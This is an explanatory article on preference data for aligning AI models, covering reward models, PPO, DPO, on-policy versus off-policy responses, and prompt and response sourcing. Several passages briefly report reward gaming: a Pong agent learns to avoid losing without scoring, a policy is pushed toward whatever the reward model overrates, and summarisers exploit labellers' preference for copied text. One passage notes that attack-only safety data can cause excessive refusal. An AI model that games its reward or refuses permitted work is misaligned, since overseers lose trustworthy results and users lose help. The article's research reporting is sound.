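# Preference data for alignment and the choice between on-policy and off-policy responses

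## What preference data is and how training uses it

Preference data is a record of judgements about an AI model's outputs. Someone gives the model an input, collects two or more outputs and notes which is better. Developers of chatbots and image generators use such records late in training. By then the model has learnt from a very large body of text or images to produce plausible output, but it can still be unhelpful or offensive. Training on preferences shifts the model towards the kind of output the judges favoured. It is one of the main methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

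*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao et al., 2024) divides preference data into prompts, responses and feedback. A prompt is the model's input, such as a question or an image description. A response is one output for that prompt, and it can also be a text or image made by a person. Feedback is a judgement of the responses, usually a choice between two of them, though it can also be a ranking or a verdict on a single response. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected.

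A complete record can be very short. This one adapts an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My professor has emailed me about an assignment I have not handed in. How should I reply? |
| Response A | Admit the delay politely and give a reason. You could write: "Dear Professor, I am sorry that my work is late. I ran into problems I had not foreseen, and you will have it by Friday." |
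| Response B | Tell them you had other things to do. Professors are used to it. |
| Feedback | A is better than B |

Most papers write a preference record as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one. The notation omits the generator, the model that wrote the two responses, although the generator affects how much the model being trained can learn from them.

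Without response B and the verdict, the record would be a demonstration: a prompt and one response worth imitating. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the stage before preference training, teaches a model to reproduce demonstrations. A preference pair adds a contrast, and people need less skill to provide one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks in which a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

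Preference data also differs from rewards that a program can check. Software can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, or run a piece of code against tests. The check gives the same result every time and is easy to repeat on a new response. Human preferences are much less consistent. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues each picked the best of four texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The two kinds of feedback can overlap, however. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts fixed rules as a source of feedback alongside human annotators, and a developer can turn a check into a preference pair by taking a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

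### From comparisons to scores

A pile of comparisons does not yet tell anyone how good a new response is. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a statistics paper of 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

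The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives $1/(1+0.368)$, or 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Only the gap matters in both systems, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a single score is meaningful only in comparison with others.

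Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of how people choose. A judge perceives each response's score plus some random noise, and picks the response with the higher perceived score. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. The formula therefore treats disagreement between judges as noise around one common score, and it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that judges almost never err when the gap between scores is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under that assumption, a gap of 1 gives a 71% chance of choosing the higher-scored response instead of 73%, and the chance never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

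### Fitting a reward model

Developers use preference data in two main ways. The older one is to train a reward model, a second network that gives a response a score. Typically it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

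$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. If the network scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is nearly three times as strong.

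Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has seen. The model under training, or policy, now writes fresh responses to a stock of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty:

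$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence between them measures how far the policy has moved:

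$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose only two responses exist, and the reference model gives each of them 50%. A policy that has shifted to 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.37. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid and to preserve some variety in the output. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the judges rated only the style.

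This procedure uses two separate sets of responses. People judge the first set, which is used to train the reward model and may be old or come from elsewhere. The policy writes the second set during reinforcement learning, and only the reward model judges it. Papers that describe PPO as learning from the model's own responses mean the second set, and this description doesn't specify who wrote the first.

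### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It starts from the same objective, for which an exact solution exists on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To compute it, someone would have to sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

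$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. With the trainable policy in place of the ideal one, the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_w = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad s_l = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

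It is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

- The fraction $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ compares how probable the chosen response is now with how probable it was under the reference model. A value above 1 means that training has made it likelier.
- The logarithm, times $\beta$, turns this fraction into the score $s_w$, the implicit reward of the chosen response.
- The second fraction gives the score $s_l$ of the rejected response in the same way, and $s_w - s_l$ is the gap between the two scores.
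- The function $\sigma$ converts the gap into a predicted probability that a judge would prefer $y_w$, exactly as in Bradley-Terry.
- The negative logarithm is small when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over all pairs in the dataset.

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both fractions are 1, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. To reach a predicted preference of 73%, the gap must reach 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a typical value, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's must then grow about 22,000-fold. Small changes per token can produce this growth, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text. If the chosen response has 100 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 10%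 is enough.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger the more wrongly the implicit scores rank the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. DPO does fit a reward model, but the policy itself provides the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people often misread DPO as having no reward model.

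The reinforcement learning objective averages over responses that the policy itself has just written, while the DPO loss averages over a dataset whose responses need not resemble anything the policy would write. Rafailov and colleagues first describe a procedure in which the reference model writes the pairs and people then judge them, but they note that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote such a dataset is unavailable, they recommend fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO training, so that it at least resembles the model that wrote them.

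### On-policy and off-policy, online and offline

On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data comes from any other source, such as an older version of the model, another model or a person. The terms online and offline describe when the feedback arrives. Online training collects judgements as it proceeds, while offline training uses a set of judgements fixed beforehand. Gao and colleagues stress that neither distinction depends on the algorithm. DPO usually runs offline, for example, but it can run online if a judge is available to compare new responses.

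| | Online feedback | Offline feedback |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy responses | Online AI feedback: the current model writes two responses and an AI judge picks one at once | DPO on pairs that the starting checkpoint wrote before training |
| Off-policy responses | BPO with two labelling phases: new judgements arrive mid-run, but the model then trains on them for hundreds of steps | DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses |

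*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes online AI feedback, a method from 2024, as preference learning on pairs that the learning policy writes itself, with a language model as the annotator. Both offline cells come from *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), in which Li and Khashabi ran DPO on two datasets with the same prompts. A pool of other models had written the responses in one dataset, and Li and Khashabi sampled new responses from their own starting model for the other.

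Gao and colleagues call training that is both online and off-policy feasible but rare. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides an example in experiments that vary how often new pairs are gathered. In the version with two labelling phases, the model writes a second batch of pairs halfway through training, then trains on that batch until the end. The runs on summaries of Reddit posts lasted 625 steps, so the newest responses were about 300 updates old by the end.

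Instead of a grid with four cells, Xu and colleagues use a single scale based on the number of labelling phases, and treat on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. A single phase is offline training, more than one is online, and a new phase at every step is on-policy. On this view, an offline run cannot be on-policy, even if the model being trained wrote the responses. In practice, online training is usually on-policy and offline training is usually off-policy. *Humanline* (2025) shortens "online on-policy" to "online" and "offline off-policy" to "offline", which it describes as the custom in the literature. The word "online" in a paper can therefore refer to the feedback, the responses or both.

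### Where authors draw the line

The harder disagreement is over whether responses from the starting checkpoint, the model before preference training, count as on-policy. Gao and colleagues consider them off-policy as soon as training has changed the weights. Li and Khashabi call responses on-policy if they come from either the SFT model or the current policy, though they acknowledge in a footnote that reinforcement learning researchers traditionally use the term more narrowly.

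The strict definition is useful because, as *SAIL* (2026) explains for image models, the policy keeps changing while a dataset collected in advance does not, so the gap between them widens throughout training. The looser definition is practical because a developer can sample the starting checkpoint once, in a single batch, and the result will normally resemble the policy's own writing much more than responses from an unrelated source do. But the two definitions can give the same experiment opposite labels. Li and Khashabi's "on-policy DPO" uses pairs from the SFT model alone, so in Gao and colleagues' terms it is off-policy from the second training step onwards. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) calls training on responses from the starting policy *offline*, and contrasts it with an online procedure in which the latest policy writes the responses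 for each round. If one study finds a benefit from on-policy data and another finds none, the reason may be that they sampled from different weights.

It is safer to ask who wrote the responses, and to think of a scale instead of a line:

| Who wrote the responses | Strict usage | Loose usage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current weights | On-policy | On-policy | Online AI feedback |
| Slightly old weights | Off-policy | On-policy | The second half of a two-phase run by Xu and colleagues |
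| The starting checkpoint | Off-policy | On-policy | "On-policy DPO" as Li and Khashabi ran it |
| A related model | Off-policy | Off-policy | Another fine-tuned version of the same base model |
| An unrelated model | Off-policy | Off-policy | The pool of models behind UltraFeedback |
| A human writer | Off-policy | Off-policy | SHP, a dataset of 385,000 preferences between human-written answers |

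The order is rough because training depends on how probable the responses are under the current policy, and their source is only a guide to that. Even the data in the top row is not always fully on-policy. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, PPO made four passes over each batch of samples, so from the second pass onwards the weights differed from those that had generated the samples.

### Early experiments

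Researchers have been concerned about stale responses since the modern form of the method began. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices while the agent learnt to maximise the predicted reward. A simulated robot learnt to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, the results were poor, because the agent's behaviour changed and the reward model had learnt only part of what mattered. In Pong, some agents learnt to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to be gathered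 while the agent is learning.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the approach to language models, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They compared online collection, in which people kept judging the current policy's texts, with offline collection, in which people judged only the original model's texts. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and the two methods did about equally well. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, human judges preferred the online model. For Reddit posts, the preference rate is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its table of human evaluations, where the rate for news articles is 65%. Online collection also scored higher on an automatic measure of summary quality, but they warn that this gap may be largely noise, since they could not afford to repeat the training runs.

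They also reported that the online system tied together labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning, so a fault in any one stopped the whole run. Quality control was also harder because bad labels could reach the reward model before anyone noticed the worker who had supplied them. The summarisation models learnt to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the copies even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy, and said that the online setting had made this harder to catch. For future work, they planned to collect labels in batches. They would label a set of responses from the starting model, train the reward model and freeze it, train the policy, and only then sample the next set from the new policy.

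## Where the prompts come from

A model gets feedback only on the kinds of request that appear in its preference data. If the data includes no translation prompts, for example, judges never compare translations. Every source of prompts over-represents some tasks and some people, so developers usually mix several sources.

### Product users and paid labellers

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of their prompts from customers of OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers use its models. They used only API requests from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. OpenAI notified customers there that it could train on what they typed, which made informed consent easier to get than it would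 have been for customers' finished products.

At first there was nothing suitable to collect. Customers seldom gave GPT-3 instructions, and a model that could follow them did not yet exist. Paid labellers therefore wrote the first prompts, in three forms:

- Plain prompts could be any task, as long as the set stayed varied.
- Few-shot prompts gave an instruction and several example queries with answers.
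- User-based prompts matched the uses that people had described when they applied for API access. A separate labeller first turned the applications into vague descriptions, to keep the applicants anonymous.

The training sets contained about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The PPO prompts all came from customers, while the other two sets also included labellers' prompts. Labellers had written the prompts for 12,845 of the 14,378 demonstrations, although a few-shot prompt with five queries counted as five examples. Contractors sorted the customers' prompts in the reward-model set by use:

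| Use | Typical request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Write a story or an advertisement | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | Answer from general knowledge | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | List some ideas | 11.2% |
| Chat | Continue a dialogue | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | Translate a text or change its tone | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | Shorten an article | 4.2% |
| Classification | Rate how sarcastic a text is | 3.5% |
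| Other | | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | Answer from a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | List the place names in an article | 1.9% |

An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of the prompts as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or more. The customers were also a narrow group, since they had sought out a service for developers. OpenAI didn't have to pay anyone to write the customers' prompts, but it had to obtain consent and remove private details. It paid labellers to write theirs, and the tasks people invent when told to may differ from what they need in daily life.

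### Public chat logs

Developers without a product of their own can use published conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the dataset has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, 478,498 of them in English. The other large collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has a million conversations with 25 models, from 210,000 IP addresses. The conversations took place on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, or in a demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot.

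Both logs are free to download, but neither is a fair sample of the public. Visitors to Chatbot Arena often came to test the models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions with many adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, showed a cluster of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of chemistry conversations in the LMSYS data. Use also varies by language. In *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), searching for information was the main use of WildChat in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, but not in English, German or Japanese. The same study cautions that data from a free, opt-in service may not reflect how speakers of each language use chatbots in general.

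A few enthusiasts can also fill a log with their hobby. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a great deal of role-play in WildChat. While preparing prompts for reinforcement learning, the researchers counted 1,284 appearances of a character called Natsuki in a set of 57,819 samples. They limited each character to ten appearances.

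Consent limits the supply further. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an earlier set of open models, excludes ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, because the users who posted them online had never agreed to their use in training. It also excludes the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback and all of HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, whose prompts came from ShareGPT.

### Existing instruction sets and adversarial prompts

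Reusing a published set of instructions is even cheaper. Some sets contain new human writing, such as Open Assistant, which volunteers created, and No Robots, which expert workers wrote. Others repackage older material. FLAN v2 compiles classic language-processing tasks, and UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from FLAN v2, so a developer who uses both may have duplicate prompts.

Prompt sets built from benchmarks over-represent tasks that a program can mark. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, a similar compilation. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to those of the team's own SFT model about 30% of the time, and the T0 model's about 27%. The researchers point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, whereas generation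 and brainstorming made up 57%. The responses in the training sets also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the prompts.

Ordinary requests rarely test a model's limits, so developers add prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The safety prompts in Tulu 3 include direct and disguised harmful requests, some taken from real conversations and some written by annotators. Models generated many of the prompts, which saves labour but favours the kinds of attack those models can produce. A set containing only attacks could also teach a model to refuse too often. CoCoNot, a dataset in the Tulu mixture, therefore pairs requests that a model should decline with similar ones that it should answer. When the Tulu 3 team left all safety data out of SFT, the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed.

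### Prompts written by models

Language models can write the prompts too. Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, starts with a small pool of tasks written by people. It gives a model a few of them as examples, the model writes new ones, and a filter discards close copies before the rest join the pool. Magpie, from 2024, needs no examples. Chat models use a fixed conversation format, with a special marker at the start of each user turn. Magpie gives a model only the text up to and including that marker, and the model continues with a request that a user might make.

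These methods use computing time instead of paid workers, but the prompts reflect the generating model's habits. In the Tulu 3 comparisons, Magpie 8B, a model trained on such data, scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat with an AI judge. This was the highest score among models of its size, but it scored only 5.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The final Tulu model scored 34.5 on AlpacaEval and 43.7 on MATH. These results are only weak evidence that the generated prompts favor chat over math, because the two models' training differed in many other ways and the Tulu team attributes many of the lowest scores in its table to formatting errors.

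Without guidance, a model also tends to write the same few kinds of prompt. To get more variety, the Tulu team used personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. The team gave GPT-4o a persona, such as a researcher who works on neural networks, and asked it to write a coding problem from that person's perspective. With about 250,000 personas, the team generated roughly 220,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems. It also generated 29,980 instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

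The persona prompts were more useful for imitation (SFT) than for preference training (DPO). Removing them from the SFT data lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows constraints in its instructions, from 72.8 to 53.6. In DPO, the persona prompts with constraints helped again, but those for mathematics and coding did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average score.

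### Two open mixtures

The Tulu and Olmo teams published their full lists of prompt sources, so their sources can be compared directly. The percentages below are shares of the prompts each team lists for preference training, which add up to about 425,000 for Tulu 3 and 259,922 for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo that answers without a long chain of reasoning.

| Kind of prompt | Tulu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct | Main sources |
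|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 37% | 24% | WildChat, UltraFeedback |
| Checkable constraints | 20% | 16% | Personas, constraints added to existing prompts |
| Safety | 15% | 10% | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
| Science, tables and classic language tasks | 8% | 20% | SciRIFF, FLAN, OpenThoughts3 |
| Mathematics | 8% | 10% | OpenMathInstruct 2, personas |
| Multilingual | 8% | 3% | Aya |
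| Programming | 3% | 16% | Evol CodeAlpaca, Python problems |

The size of a source is a poor guide to its share of the mixture. OpenMathInstruct 2 supplied 22 million of the 23.3 million prompts that the Tulu team gathered, but only 26,356 of those in the preference pool. WildChat's share fell from 24% to 12% between the two projects. The Olmo team had decided early on to cap it at 35% of the prompts, and a footnote suggests they did so because they had spent a month reading WildChat prompts and disliked them.

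### Cleaning and balancing

Raw prompt collections need several kinds of filtering. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues treated prompts with a long shared opening as duplicates, accepted at most 200 prompts from each user so that no one user could dominate the data, and removed personal information from the training prompts. They also kept each user's prompts entirely in the training, validation or test set, because testing a model on prompts from users in its training data would overstate its performance.

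Questions from public benchmarks are harder to keep out, because they circulate in many datasets. The Tulu team counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell in eight-token runs shared with a training prompt. This catches a mathematics problem in which only the numbers have changed. The team also tried comparing meanings with embeddings, numerical representations of text, but could not reliably separate paraphrases from questions on similar subjects. Token matching removed 11.3% of NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset, and 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat. Ettinger and colleagues reused it for Olmo 3 but ignored stock phrases and runs mostly of single mathematical symbols, which had caused false alarms.

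Topic balancing depends more on taste. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject and removed or reduced the number of those that did not suit a text model, such as requests for pictures, as well as surplus greetings. They judged from hand-written test questions that the model behaved better afterwards. Both teams added prompts from Aya, a multilingual dataset, instead of relying on the mix of languages in chat logs.

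Another filter keeps prompts on which the model's responses differ in quality. If five answers are equally good, a label that prefers one of them is nearly random. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) measures the difference as the variance of the predicted preference across pairs of responses to one prompt. In the experiments, a reward model scored five responses to each prompt from UltraFeedback and a Chatbot Arena dataset, and the best and worst formed the training pair. DPO on the prompts with the highest variance consistently gave better results than DPO on random or low-variance prompts. It also beat a simpler rule that keeps the half of the prompts with the largest gap between any two scores. But the selection changes the pairs as well as the prompts, so some of the benefit may come from clearer contrasts between the responses.

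### Experiments that vary the prompts

Most comparisons of preference datasets change the prompts, responses and judgements all at once. Several experiments in *Tulu 3* come closer to isolating the effect of the prompts. One compared collecting more prompts with making more pairs from each prompt. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, enough for six pairs. The team kept the same 64,000 prompts and built datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. After DPO, the largest dataset gave about the same average score as the smallest, with slight losses in reading comprehension, school mathematics and chat. When the team increased the number of unique prompts instead, several scores rose noticeably. Six pairs from four responses mostly repeat the same information, which probably explains the difference.

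Adding unique prompts helps only up to a point. Ettinger and colleagues varied the size of the Olmo 3 preference dataset and found that chat and logic-puzzle scores improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 examples, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept improving for longer. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

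The evidence on reusing SFT prompts is mixed. The Tulu team compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in SFT with unseen prompts from the same datasets, and the unseen prompts gave slightly better results after DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise uses only prompts that the model did not see in SFT. But in the Tulu mixing experiments, a mixture with reused WildChat prompts averaged 62.27, and adding unseen WildChat prompts lowered the average to 61.55. All the published mixtures fell between 60.54 and 62.27, so the choice of prompts changed the average by less than two points. For comparison, five SFT runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. Novelty seems to matter less than the overall mixture, and the best mixture contained both seen and unseen prompts.

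Choosing prompts to target a model's weakness can make that weakness worse. Ettinger and colleagues combined 50,000 examples from a broad mixture with 50,000 from a single subject, and found that extra programming prompts lowered the programming scores. Their explanation is that a prompt's subject does not determine what a model learns from its two responses, since two answers to a coding question may differ in length or clarity while the code is equally good. Guided by these trials, they built nine mixtures by hand, and the best beat near-uniform sampling.

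Researchers have studied prompt difficulty more in reinforcement learning with checkable answers than in preference training. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team sampled eight answers to each problem and dropped problems that the model solved at least six times. The team also trained the SFT model on two sets of problems, one filtered by its own success rate and the other by that of the stronger DPO model. The results were similar, so the problems that only the DPO model solved often added little. This finding may not carry over to preference pairs, because two correct answers can still differ in clarity or tone.

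### New responses to old prompts

On-policy sampling doesn't update the prompts, so a developer can sample every response from the current model and still train on questions people asked in 2023.

What people ask depends partly on the chatbot they are using. Ouyang and colleagues found that customers wrote different prompts for GPT-3 than for InstructGPT, and tested their models on both kinds to be fair to GPT-3. WildChat's users were mainly talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they had little reason to request things those models couldn't do. Newer uses can also be missing from preference data. Olmo 3's SFT data has 227,579 prompts for using external tools, but its preference data has no tool-use category. To cover longer conversations, the Olmo 3 team had to generate 10,000 artificial ones.

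Newer logs are not necessarily more representative. WildChat-4.8M extends the original collection to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily traffic late in that period, much of which did not look like conversation. The researchers kept only conversations from before September 2024, dropping the most recent eleven months.

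## How responses are sampled and paired

For a prompt such as "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", a developer collects several responses and picks two to make a pair. The simplest way to get these responses is to have the model being trained answer the question several times. The answers vary because the model writes one token at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution.

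### Sampling from one model

Temperature, written $T$, controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses this instead:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model is about to name the first step and gives "blot" a probability of 60%, "rinse" 30% and "rub" 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so its answers are nearly all the same.

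Nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens by keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold, then rescaling those probabilities. With a threshold of 90%, "blot" and "rinse" remain, at 67% and 33%, and "rub" can't appear. Removing unlikely tokens helps because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and one absurd choice can spoil the rest of an answer. Top-k sampling is similar but keeps a fixed number of tokens. Gao and colleagues also list beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones, though its outputs often differ by only a few words.

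These settings make even "on-policy" samples slightly off-policy, since a model sampled at temperature 0.8 writes from a sharpened version of its own distribution.

Developers also have to decide how many responses to draw per prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled responses at temperature 0.8, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed opponent, corrected for the AI judge's bias toward long answers. Drawing five responses per prompt instead of two raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 31.9% to 45.2%. Larger samples bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five responses is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the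 best of 200 is only 2.7 above it.

### Tree search for multi-step solutions

Two complete solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in every line, so a verdict on the pair doesn't show where the worse one went wrong. Monte Carlo tree search varies the solution step by step. Gao and colleagues divide it into four phases, which the search repeats many times:

1. Selection: starting from the question, the search follows steps that have often led to good results or that it has rarely tried.
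2. Expansion: the model writes a new next step at the point the search has reached.
3. Simulation: the model continues from there to a final answer, which a program or another scorer checks.
4. Backpropagation: the result updates the success record of every step on that path.

After many rounds, one version of step three might have led to the right answer in eight of ten attempts, and another version in one of ten. A developer can make a preference pair from these two steps, which follow the same opening. The method requires many completions per problem and a way to score them, so it suits mathematics better than household advice.

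### Other sources of candidates

A developer can also ask several models the same question. The best-known example is UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built as follows:

1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets.
2. They set up a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and drew four at random for each prompt.
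3. For each response, they added a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's request. The principles concerned instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty or helpfulness. The researchers wrote one for each quality, and GPT-4 wrote ten more from each example.
4. GPT-4 scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities.
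5. They turned the scores into 340,025 pairs. This is fewer than six per prompt, because tied responses give no preference.

The pool deliberately includes several sizes of the same model family. If all the good answers came from one family, a reward model could learn to recognise that family's style instead of quality. With the 7-billion, 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in the pool, responses written in a similar style can have good or bad content.

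A pool of only strong models can work badly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared pools with the same method of choosing pairs. Training on responses from all 30 models gave a mean gain of 0.112 across four benchmarks. The 15 smallest models gave 0.073 and the 15 largest only 0.017, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest gave 0.090. Large models probably give answers of similar quality, which leaves little contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

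A developer can also create the rejected response on purpose, by asking a model for a bad answer or by planting an error in a good one, such as advice to iron the wine stain dry. Nobody then has to judge the pair. But planted errors may differ from the mistakes that the model being trained makes itself, in which case training against them would teach it little.

People can also write the responses, as in SHP, whose questions cover 18 subject areas. Or a person can edit a model's answer, with the edited version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. The two differ only where the editor saw a fault. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes an automated version, in which a second model polishes the current model's responses and the polished text becomes the chosen response.

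### Choosing two responses from many

The usual rule, best against worst, takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Best against random keeps the same chosen response but draws the rejected one from the rest. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites earlier work that found the two about equally good on several tasks. Another rule sets a minimum score gap and discards pairs below it, because a small difference may only be noise in the reward model. (Whether the gap itself helps, or only the quality of the chosen response, is a separate dispute.)

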